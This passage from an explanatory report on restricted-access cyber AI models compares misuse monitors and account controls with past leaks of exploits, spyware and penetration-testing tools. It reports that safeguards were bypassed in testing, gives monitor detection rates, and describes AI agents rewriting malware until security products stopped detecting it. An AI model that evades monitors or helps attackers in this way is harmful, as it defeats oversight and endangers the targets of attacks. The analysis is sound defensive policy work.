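Many businesses get these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the monitoring depends on the service. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. On Amazon Bedrock, a separate service, the data stays with Amazon, and on Google's Agent Platform it stays with Google. Customers who want a permissive version on Google's platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

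The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, but Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support this. So for now, only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme on Bedrock. This means every approved user there is exempt from the storage that Anthropic considers necessary for finding complex misuse. Anthropic plans to admit other organisations once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available on Bedrock, and those customers' logs will be in their own cloud accounts.

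OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6-Cyber through Amazon Bedrock. Its Daybreak overview doesn't specify whether OpenAI or Amazon monitors the traffic there, or who would investigate an alert.

### What the developers have measured

OpenAI has published tests of its models' refusals and its monitors. Outside OpenAI, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tests a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model Beam-501B-A23B, and compares it with a monitor that reads only the text.

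| Test | Result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber jailbreaks | 59.0% refused | The model alone, without classifiers |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber jailbreaks | 91.5% refused | The model alone, without classifiers |
| GPT-5.6 misuse monitor | 80.6% flagged | Deliberately difficult cyber examples |
| Alfano and colleagues, text monitor | 72.7% flagged | Harmful pieces of agents' work |
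| Alfano and colleagues, activation classifier | 93.1% flagged | Harmful pieces of agents' work |

None of these figures measures the chance of catching an approved attacker. OpenAI ran the refusal tests on its standard models, and refusals matter much less for a customer whose version it has trained to refuse less. It also used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, which partly explains why Sol did so badly. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed the public safeguards in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, though the institute had inside information that a real attacker wouldn't have.

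The 80.6% for the GPT-5.6 monitor is a share of test examples, not of accounts, so it isn't directly comparable to the 80% in the false-alarm example. An attacker who makes 50 harmful requests gives the monitor 50 chances to catch them, so it could catch a larger share of attackers than of requests. It could also catch a smaller share if attackers' requests look like authorised work.

False alarms add up in the same way. Alfano and colleagues set their classifier to flag at most 5% of harmless traces (records of an agent's work). At a 5% rate, an honest tester who produced 100 traces would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. A developer therefore can't send every flag to an analyst and needs further checks to decide which accounts deserve attention. The computing load is less of an obstacle, at least for this kind of classifier. Running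 it on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once.

OpenAI's system cards and Anthropic's programme rules don't report how many approved users the companies have caught misusing a model, what share of such users they expect to catch, or how long detection takes. Detection time matters because an attacker may already have a working exploit when caught. If a developer catches eight out of ten attackers, but four of those eight already have a working exploit, it may have stopped only four attacks, and D would be nearer 0.4 than 0.8.

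The known cases suggest that detection may be slow. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys for a month, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm nine days after its agents had found the credentials. Neither case involved an approved customer, however, and OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since July. Either company could better estimate its detection time by having a trusted testing firm use its approved account to attack a dummy company. The monitoring team would not be warned, and the firm would count the days until the provider contacted it.

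## How have restricted exploits and attack tools leaked?

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer because the customer never has a copy of the model. Most sellers of older attack tools delivered copies, and many of those copies ended up with spies and criminals. Those leaks are also relevant to hosted models, because a customer can copy the exploits a model writes.

### Hacking Team, July 2015

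Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Someone broke into its network, and on 5 July 2015 its internal files began to appear online. The leak came to 400 gigabytes, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* (2015). It included the code of Hacking Team's Android spyware and exploits for previously unknown flaws in Windows and in Adobe's Flash Player, which most web browsers then used to play video.

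Criminals almost immediately added the first Flash exploit to exploit kits, which are packages of attack code that run on a web page and try to break into each visitor's computer. Patricia (2015) reported in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* that Flash attacks on customers of the security company F-Secure began to rise on 6 July, one day after the leak. Adobe published a warning on 7 July and a patch on 8 July, and the attacks started to decline about two days later. By then, at least six exploit kits had included the exploit. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, Angler, was using it to install ransomware.

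The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, said attackers had started using Hacking Team's leaked exploit faster than in almost any other case it had seen, and thought the company's detailed instructions might be the reason. Professional sellers test their exploits and explain them to customers, so a thief gets working exploits with instructions.

Researchers found two more Flash zero-days in the leaked Hacking Team files within days, and Angler added one of them before Adobe had a patch. Others found flaws in Internet Explorer and Windows. But software makers can also use a public leak to find and fix flaws. These flaws became useless against updated computers within a week or two, whereas Hacking Team might otherwise have used them quietly for years. The Android spyware was a more lasting loss because criminals could adapt its code, as Trend Micro expected them to.

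### Spyware exploits on Mongolian government websites

Software makers get no warning when an exploit changes hands in secret. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers hacked two Mongolian government websites and used them to attack visitors' phones. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Lecigne (2024) reports that Google's Threat Analysis Group had moderate confidence that the attackers were APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Their exploits closely resembled ones that Google had already seen from two rival spyware companies, NSO Group and Intellexa.

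| Attacks in Mongolia | What the exploit attacked | Earlier user | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 and February 2024 | The iPhone's browser engine | Intellexa, September 2023 | Same trigger code and same supporting framework |
| July 2024 | Chrome on Android | NSO, May 2024 | Very similar trigger, but a different design that worked on fewer versions |
| July 2024 | Chrome's sandbox | Intellexa, in an exploit for a 2021 flaw | Similar code for a different flaw |

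In the first two cases, the known Russian use came only about two months after the spyware company's known use. The spyware companies had used these exploits as zero-days, but patches were available by the time of the Mongolian attacks, so the exploits worked only on phones whose owners hadn't updated them.

Google doesn't know how the attackers got the exploits, and it told The Record that it didn't know whether Intellexa or NSO had knowingly sold them to Russia. Lecigne thinks the code that the iPhone exploit shares with Intellexa's strongly suggests the same author or supplier, so Intellexa and the Russian group may both have bought it from a third party. The Chrome exploit looks more like an adaptation of NSO's. The attackers might have captured the original when somebody used it, since an exploit has to reach the victim's device to work. If so, even perfect vetting of NSO's customers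 might not have prevented the leak.

### Coruna and DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows one iPhone exploit kit through three groups of users in a single year. The kit, called Coruna, contained 23 exploits that combined into five complete chains, covering iOS 13.0 (released September 2019) to 17.2.1 (released December 2023). When someone opened a web page containing the kit, the kit identified the phone's model and software version and loaded the matching exploits.

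- In February 2025 Google captured parts of the kit being used by a customer of a surveillance company, which Google doesn't name.
- In summer 2025 a suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, had it on many hacked Ukrainian websites. The group attacked only selected iPhone users in one location.
- At the end of 2025 a criminal group operating from China, UNC6691, had it on a large number of fake financial websites. This group attacked iPhone users wherever they were.

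The criminals wanted money, so their version searched a phone's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the recovery words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. It could also load modules to steal from 18 wallet apps. The mobile security company iVerify, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), called its use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

It is unclear how the kit got from one group to the next. Google thinks the case points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. An employee of the original maker could also have sold it, as has happened elsewhere. Nobody has publicly established who made it. The code has detailed comments in native English, and iVerify saw similarities to earlier tools from people affiliated with the US government, but both are weak evidence of its origin.

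Coruna was also old by the time the criminals had it. In January 2024, almost two years earlier, Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it exploited, but the kit could still steal from people who hadn't updated their phones. Google also warns that Coruna's users now have advanced techniques for defeating the iPhone's defences, which they can combine with newly discovered flaws even after the old ones are patched.

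A second set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, spread even faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces it to several users from November 2025 onwards, including the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense, a group targeting people in Saudi Arabia, and UNC6353 again. It used six vulnerabilities and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Each user evidently had its own copy and could change it, because the copies differed. UNC6353's lacked the support for iOS 18.7 that earlier users had, and the version used against people in Saudi Arabia sometimes loaded the wrong exploit for the phone.

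About a week after Google published its findings on 18 March 2026, someone leaked a version of DarkSword on GitHub. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially at risk. iVerify co-founder Matthias Frielingsdorf warned, as AppleInsider reported, that the exploits would work "out of the box" for people with no iPhone expertise. Apple had already released patches, so the danger was again to people who hadn't installed them. In May, Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) noted that attackers were using the leaked version more broadly.

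### Cobalt Strike's screening

Spyware companies sell to a few dozen governments. Companies that sell penetration-testing tools are a closer match for trusted-access programmes, because many of their customers are private security firms and the seller checks who they are. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, is the best known of these tools. Testers use it to control computers in a network they have broken into and to imitate a skilled attacker. Fortra, its current owner, acknowledges that the tool is designed to differ little from the malware it imitates.

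Fortra screens every order and trial request. It looks for signs of deception, considers the customer's location and whether the planned use is plausible, and checks foreign customers against US government lists of prohibited parties. It deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading security software. The full version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates, so investigators who find one of these files in an attack may be able to trace the licence.

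The screening does catch people. Raphael Mudge, who created Cobalt Strike, described a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department. The identity and location looked fine, but his company refused because it couldn't see why a small police force would need the product. A strangely worded reply came from the same address, which began with "biz350", a model of office printer, and the sender's name was now "Minolta Copier". Mudge concluded that someone had hacked the department, and telephoned to warn it. A check of documents alone might have approved the request, since the police department was real.

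Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike despite the restrictions. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reports that they cracked the trial version by removing its licensing restrictions, and that unauthorised copies then appeared on dark-web marketplaces. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* mentions that the cracked trials contained leftover test markers, including one that antivirus programs are designed to recognise. A clean copy was therefore worth paying for, and a member of one criminal forum offered $25,000 to anyone in the US who would buy a licensed copy and pass it on. So the restrictions made the best version expensive for criminals, at least for a while.

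The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike still did a lot of damage. Microsoft estimates that hackers used them to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. In 2021 attackers used one against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft has also found government-linked groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using cracked copies, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

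### What fell by 80%

Fortra couldn't recall the cracked copies, so it targeted the servers that criminals used to control them. In March 2023 a US federal court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to act against these servers by notifying internet providers, who would help take them offline. In July 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led a larger international operation, Morpheus, which had taken three years to prepare. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, who took down 593 of them, or 86%.

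In early 2025, Fortra (2025) said that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. It also said the average time between finding a server and taking it down was now less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide.

Fortra doesn't explain how it counted. Nobody can count the copies on criminals' computers, so the figure presumably reflects the servers and files that Fortra and its partners could see. It would fall whether criminals stopped using Cobalt Strike or hid it better. The British security firm Bridewell says attackers are getting better at hiding their control servers.

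Other companies' counts look much less dramatic:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen in use | Down 80% from 2023 to early 2025 |
| Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) | Control servers for attack and testing tools | Cobalt Strike's share fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, with a "slight decline" in its detections |
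| Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) | Internet addresses linked to malicious activity or testing tools | More than 6,000 for Cobalt Strike in 2025, the most of any tool |

These results don't necessarily contradict Fortra's. Recorded Future compares 2024 with 2025, so it would miss any large drop in 2023. Its count also appears to include servers that honest testers run. As an invented example, suppose 300 of 1,000 visible servers used unauthorised copies. If that number fell by 80%, to 60, the total would fall by only 24%.

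The crackdown probably reduced criminal use of Cobalt Strike, though it's hard to tell by how much. Fortra's 80% figure doesn't show that attacks fell by the same amount, because a criminal who loses one server can rent another or switch tools. The court order also came 11 years after the product went on sale.

### Why one customer's copy is enough

Brute Ratel is a commercial alternative to Cobalt Strike designed to avoid detection by security software. In 2022 a cracked copy began to circulate among criminals. Recorded Future thinks leaks on criminal forums contributed to Brute Ratel's wider spread. By 2025 it was one of the ten most common threats Bridewell tracked.

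Shellter Elite, which disguises a security tester's program so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it, leaked in 2025. Its makers said that they vetted their customers, but that a company that had recently bought licences leaked its copy. Criminals used it to hide programs that steal passwords. The makers had no way to take back the copy, though they could refuse to deal with that customer again.

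Even if each customer is unlikely to leak a tool, a leak becomes likely when there are many customers. Suppose a seller has 200 customers, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. With 2,000 customers, a leak is practically certain.

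Once a copy is public, it no longer matters how well the seller vetted its other customers. In the formula, L (the share of attacks whose authors get access anyway) can jump from almost nothing to nearly 1. D (the share of those attacks that monitoring stops) falls to almost nothing, because the seller can't see what people do with a cracked copy.

Sellers can reduce the risk of leaks by having fewer customers. MDSec, which makes a competing tool called Nighthawk, requires customers to buy at least three licences and doesn't sell to individuals, contractors or one-person teams. It found that this made vetting much easier, because most applicants are now established teams. It also believes that trial versions that customers run themselves are one of the most likely ways for a product to leak. AI developers have similar reasons to reserve their most permissive versions for organisations. But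 they also want to approve many more defenders, which would be very dangerous if each one received a copy of the model.

### What changes when the model is hosted

With hosted models, the same 1% risk has a different result. If attackers obtain two of 200 approved accounts, two individuals or groups gain access, and the developer can close both accounts when it finds out. The other 198 customers can keep their access.

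The developer can also change the model for everyone at once. Fortra can add protections to new versions of Cobalt Strike, but criminals can keep using old ones, which is why Fortra's campaign mostly targets "legacy" copies. If OpenAI improves a classifier, an attacker can't keep using the previous one. During the US government's block in June, Anthropic shut out every customer, which the seller of a copied tool could not have done.

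Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to run much of its operation against Ukrainian and European governments and drone manufacturers. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic disrupted the group's use of Claude, so the group would have needed another model to continue this work in the same way. But Anthropic could do nothing about DarkSword, which the group also had, and the group presumably kept the malware that Claude had already rewritten.

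### The exploits are still files

An approved customer who asks a permissive model for an exploit gets a file or text that they can email, put in a report or leave on a badly protected server. A customer with the 948 Linux exploits that GPT-6 Cyber wrote in testing would have many more than the 23 in Coruna, though most would probably each be less valuable than a chain that takes over an iPhone. Anyone who stole the collection could use it without access to the model.

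Attackers can steal model-written exploits from the customer's computers or from the conversations that providers or customers store to help detect misuse.

These exploits should usually become obsolete sooner than those used in spyware, because an honest defender reports the flaw so that the maker can fix it, whereas a spyware company wants it to stay open. The risk is highest from the discovery of a flaw until most users have installed the patch. Coruna shows that this period can last for years on neglected devices. An approved customer could shorten this period by reporting flaws promptly, and could limit the damage from a theft by deleting working exploits once the patch has passed its tests.

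### If someone stole the model itself

Stolen model parameters would be much more like a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. A thief who copied them from OpenAI or Anthropic could run the model outside the developer's control and publish it for anyone with enough computing power to use. Neither company appears to have reported such a theft.

A model's parameters are harder to steal than a testing tool in one respect, because a careless customer can't leak them. But attackers stole Hacking Team's exploits from its own network, so keeping a tool away from customers doesn't protect it if the maker's security fails. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, which would stop many small criminals from using a stolen one at first, though a government or a well-funded group could run it or sell access to others.

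A stolen model could cause damage for longer than the exploits leaked from Hacking Team did. Adobe made the stolen Flash exploits useless against updated computers by fixing three flaws. No patch would make a stolen model useless, because attackers could use it to look for new flaws in the patched software. It would become less useful only as defenders fixed the flaws it could find.

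## How do insiders, suppliers and stolen credentials open restricted access?

Someone can misuse a restricted model without stealing its parameters by using an account that already has permission to run it. The account might belong to a dishonest employee, a supplier with weak controls, or an honest customer who has lost an API key, the secret string that lets a program use a model on its owner's account. Vetting customers does little to prevent this misuse, because the organisation that applied for access really is what it claims to be.

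### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant, owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days and writes exploits for them, which it sells only to the US government and its allies. Choosing its customers carefully did not prevent a leak by an insider. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

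According to court documents described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams first contacted the broker, Operation Zero, in April 2022, using the name "John Taylor". His first contract was for about $240,000 and a later one was for $2 million. In total, the contracts promised him more than $4 million, but the documents confirm only that he received more than $1.3 million. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protected it from outside hackers but not from Williams, who had legitimate access and copied the code onto a portable drive.

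Trenchant learned in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker was selling one of its components. It opened an internal investigation and assigned Williams to supervise the person running it. The investigation found no break-in. Trenchant then fired one of Williams's subordinates, and Zero Day reports that, according to prosecutors, Williams stood by while the man took the blame.

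Williams kept selling for months after his employer knew that something was wrong. The FBI was running its own investigation. In June 2025 he sold the broker another tool under a contract worth $500,000, and he met the FBI days later. In a July interview he told agents how a thief would most likely have got the code out, describing the method he had used. The agents confronted him with their evidence later that summer, and he confessed.

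It is hard to tell how much harm Williams did. Prosecutors put the loss at $35 million, a figure that seems to come from his own guess at what two of the tools were worth. The court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to give up. The $35 million and $10 million figures reflect lost business, not damage from attacks. As with the Coruna kit, the tools apparently spread beyond the first buyer. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as saying that the broker resold them to at least one unauthorised user, and Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. The US attorney thought the exploits had "likely" been used against numerous victims, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* does not name any.

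An employee of an approved AI customer could do much the same with exploits that a hosted model had written. The provider might have a log of the requests, but they would look like part of the employee's job, and the theft itself would happen on the employer's computers, where the provider can't see it. Trenchant's choice of investigator also points to a weakness in the private monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing. The customer's own staff look into alerts under these systems, so at Trenchant the person overseeing them could have been Williams.

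### The programmer at NSO

A theft at NSO Group in 2018 ended much sooner. Israeli prosecutors charged a former programmer with stealing the code of Pegasus, the company's phone spyware. They alleged that he copied it after managers called him to a hearing about his dismissal, then offered it on the dark web for $50 million in cryptocurrency. A would-be buyer told NSO, and police arrested the programmer within weeks.

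The two men probably fared so differently because of their buyers. Williams dealt with a professional broker who wanted to keep buying from him, while the NSO programmer had to advertise to strangers, one of whom reported him. An insider with a good contact is therefore much harder to catch than one who has to look for a buyer.

### Incident responders who attacked companies

The developers of the ransomware gang BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, wrote software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and "affiliates" used it to carry out attacks in return for most of the ransom. In 2023, three of those affiliates were American security professionals whose jobs were to help companies recover from such attacks. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were ransom negotiators at DigitalMint, which hired Martin only after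 Martino had started working with the gang.

According to the *Indictment* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the group attacked five companies between May and November 2023. They demanded about $10 million from a medical device maker in Tampa, $5 million from a doctor's office in California, $1 million from an engineering company and $300,000 from a drone manufacturer. The fifth victim was a pharmaceutical company. Only the device maker paid, and the amount was $1,274,781. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* adds that the three men gave the gang 20% of the ransom and split the rest, and that their attack on the doctor's office led to a leak of patient data.

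The grand jury charged Goldberg and Martin with extortion, conspiracy to commit extortion, and intentional damage to a protected computer. Both pleaded guilty to the conspiracy charge in December 2025 and received four-year sentences. Martino received 70 months in July 2026. In five cases, he had also sold BlackCat the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients. Investigators seized $10 million in assets from him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

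The FBI interviewed Goldberg in June 2025, 25 months after the attack on the device maker. CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat* reports that he confessed and said he had wanted to get out of debt. Ten days later he flew to Paris on a one-way ticket, and authorities arrested him in September when he landed in Mexico City. The article does not explain what first led the FBI to him. CyberScoop reports that DigitalMint says it knew nothing of Martino's crimes and that the attacks took place outside its systems.

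All three would have been good applicants for a defensive tier, since incident response is one of the main uses of both Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. An employer like Sygnia could easily have qualified and given a manager like Goldberg an account. But the men didn't use their employers' tools for the attacks, because BlackCat supplied what they needed and work accounts would have left evidence with their employers. A careful insider today might likewise avoid a monitored model and carry out the attack without it.

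### Microsoft's early warnings

An insider can be a whole organisation. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products before the company releases patches, so that they can prepare protections for their customers. The same details would be just as useful to an attacker, so the partners sign non-disclosure agreements. MAPP is therefore a fairly close precedent for trusted access, although it provides information rather than a model.

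One leak is well established. In March 2012 somebody published code for attacking a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) acknowledged that the code appeared to match what the company had sent its partners. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team, suggesting that it leaked from the partner programme and not from the researcher who had found the flaw. Two months later, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) publicly named Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, as responsible. Microsoft had determined that the company broke its agreement, and removed it from the programme. No court tested this finding, but the markers support it.

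The evidence for a second leak, in 2025, is much weaker. That July, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft had notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers, thought "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in the programme had used the information to write the exploits. He cited the timing and the fact that most of the attack traffic came from China. His suspicion is reasonable, but attackers could have found the flaws themselves, and the source of the traffic doesn't identify a leaker. Microsoft investigated and declined to name any company.

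Microsoft limited access to its early-warning programme for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that these companies now get a general written description when the patch comes out, and no longer get working attack code. About a dozen Chinese companies were in the programme.

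This was probably the right response even if nobody leaked anything in 2025. A partner in such a country could pass on the details by obeying the law, and vetting it for honesty would not prevent that. The response disadvantages honest Chinese security companies and their customers, who now start preparing their defences on the day attackers can start studying the patch.

### Mythos Preview, from its first day

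A small group of unapproved users got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's original report, published two weeks later. The group met in a private Discord channel, where members collected information about unreleased AI models. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

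A second supplier, the AI training company Mercor, may have contributed unintentionally. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group used information about Anthropic that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor. He adds that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. It is unclear whether the investigation has ended.

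The group apparently did nothing harmful. It said it was motivated by curiosity, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* repeats Bloomberg's finding that the group used the model for "building simple websites". (CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access at the time.) One member also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

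This group added nothing to L in the formula, because L is a share of attacks, but that seems to have been luck. If a few hobbyists could get in on the first day, a criminal group with the same contact presumably could have too, and it would not have shown a journalist its access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the access from Bloomberg and not from its own monitoring, though it could have known already.

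Better vetting of customers wouldn't have helped, since the contractor worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's published security requirements for its verification programme apply to enrolled customers. Anthropic presumably has separate rules for its suppliers, but at least one supplier's controls were evidently weaker than the restriction they were supposed to support. Outside evaluators are in a similar position, because they often need models with the safeguards turned down.

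David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. His general point is plausible, although the Discord group reportedly got in through a contractor, not one of those companies. He also thought China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the group got in.

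### Three cases of stolen keys

Anthropic has documented more thefts of credentials than of anything else that gives access to its models. In the cases its September report describes, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaching Anthropic's own systems.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one of these keys, and with it the owner's account, for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity-verification company and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

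The hacktivist who used stolen keys in a month-long campaign wrote a program to search public software packages for keys that developers had left in them by mistake. The program then switched between the working keys, so that the attacker's requests mixed with those of the real owners.

A third actor, the Russian-speaking group that failed to get a pre-release Claude model, deliberately targeted AI companies. It had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial platforms. It then manipulated one AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models, and used those keys for further attacks. Next it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with similar methods.

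According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide activity under the owner's name. Criminals have built a market on the first two. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking gang sold "discounted Claude access" that secretly ran on a different model, and stole its buyers' real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

The main worry with restricted models is that misuse of a stolen account could pass for the customer's normal work. Breaking into servers should stand out on a retailer's account, but a penetration-testing firm does it every week. A thief with the firm's key would get its permissive settings and a plausible explanation for using them. Nobody is known to have done this with a Mythos model. However, Anthropic's verification programme also covered several Opus and Sonnet models before October, so a stolen key could in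 principle have given a thief access to those models with relaxed safeguards.

### What the account rules close off

Anthropic and OpenAI now make approved customers protect their accounts better than ordinary customers do. The rules work best against stolen credentials.

Anthropic requires customers in Defense Access, its lowest tier, to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will bar them from using API keys from 15 December 2026. It recommends workload identity federation instead, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary pass. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off on Anthropic's own developer console.

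A seven-day limit would have cut the three-week case to one week at most, and a month-long campaign would have needed at least five keys. The hacktivist could probably have found five, since the search was automated. Expiry also does little against a thief who still has access to the victim's computer. Anthropic describes malware that kept watching for new sessions and sent each one to the attacker after the victim reset the old one.

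Physical security keys address a different weakness, phishing. A fake sign-in page can collect a password or a code sent by text message, but a security key checks the site's address and won't work on a fake one. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a security key and disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts. They can still sign in with a passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a phone or computer. In December, Anthropic will extend its requirement for phishing-resistant sign-in to Defense Access.

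For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Someone who copied a key would have to send requests through the customer's network, which is harder and gives the customer a chance to notice. Anthropic asks its upper-tier customers for controls on outbound traffic, which restrict where their machines can send data. These controls could also make it harder for an employee to send stolen exploits to a buyer.

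| Measure | Dishonest employee | Supplier | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived API keys, or none | Little effect | Limits how long a leaked key works | Strong, unless the thief can keep stealing new ones |
| Physical security keys | No effect | Stops some account theft | Strong against fake sign-in pages, weak against stolen sessions |
| Limits on the number of users | Fewer people who could go wrong | Helps only if the supplier's staff count | Fewer accounts to steal |
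| Approved network addresses | Blocks use from elsewhere | Blocks use from elsewhere | Strong, unless the thief is inside the network |
| Background checks | Catches some people with a record | Helps only if the supplier does them | No effect |

The supplier column assumes that the developer applies the same rules to its own contractors.

Anthropic's user limits for the two higher tiers are fairly strict, because every administrator counts towards them. If a customer on the developer console exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the permissive settings until it removes someone, which gives customers a strong reason to keep the number of users low. But Defense Access has no default limit, so a large company could give thousands of employees somewhat relaxed safeguards.

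Background checks at hiring can find an old conviction, but they can't predict what someone will do after several years of good work, so they look weak against people like Williams. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, and had presumably passed much tougher checks than a testing firm would run. Money worries aren't a reliable sign either. Goldberg said he was in debt, and Williams's lawyer said his client had money troubles, but Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it.

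Trenchant might have caught Williams sooner if its investigator had reported to someone outside Williams's chain of command, or if copying exploit code off the isolated network had required a second person's approval. An approved AI customer could adopt both rules fairly cheaply for the exploits its model writes.

### How often this happens

These cases show that people abuse each of the three routes, but not how often. Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, and prosecutors only charge people they have caught. Calculating a usable rate would require counting everyone who had access as well as those who abused it.

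Microsoft's programme comes closest, because it has run for a long time with a limited set of partners. It had one established leak between 2008 and 2025, and perhaps a second. Other leaks could easily have escaped notice if partners passed details on privately. The programme's partners are companies that receive documents, so its record is weak evidence about the risks from individual employees or stolen keys.

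The expected number of misuse cases depends heavily on the missing rate. Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 people with permissive access, or 15,000 people in all. If one in 10,000 misuses it in a given year, the developer should expect one or two cases. If one in 1,000 does, it should expect 15. The cases above are not enough to choose between those rates with any confidence.

The lack of reported insiders at approved AI customers is also weak evidence so far, because these programmes are new. If an employee of an approved customer had started selling model-written exploits in April 2026, and identifying them took as long as it did with Goldberg or Williams, the case would become public in 2028 or 2029.

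## What have export controls on intrusion software achieved?

Governments also use export licences to vet the buyers of attack tools. Export controls and related penalties have cost several spyware companies a lot of money and probably helped close one. They have also hindered defenders, and some licensed buyers later spied on journalists and politicians. Nobody seems to have shown whether the controls reduced the number of attacks.

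### How a licence works

Suppose an Italian company wants to sell phone spyware to a police force in North Africa. It first checks whether the product is on the list of controlled items. If it is, the company applies for a licence, stating the item, the buyer (the "end user") and the intended use. The buyer usually signs a promise to use the product only for that purpose. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it or add conditions. Exporting without a required licence is a crime. Some companies can get a general licence, which covers sales to a set of countries without a separate decision on each one.

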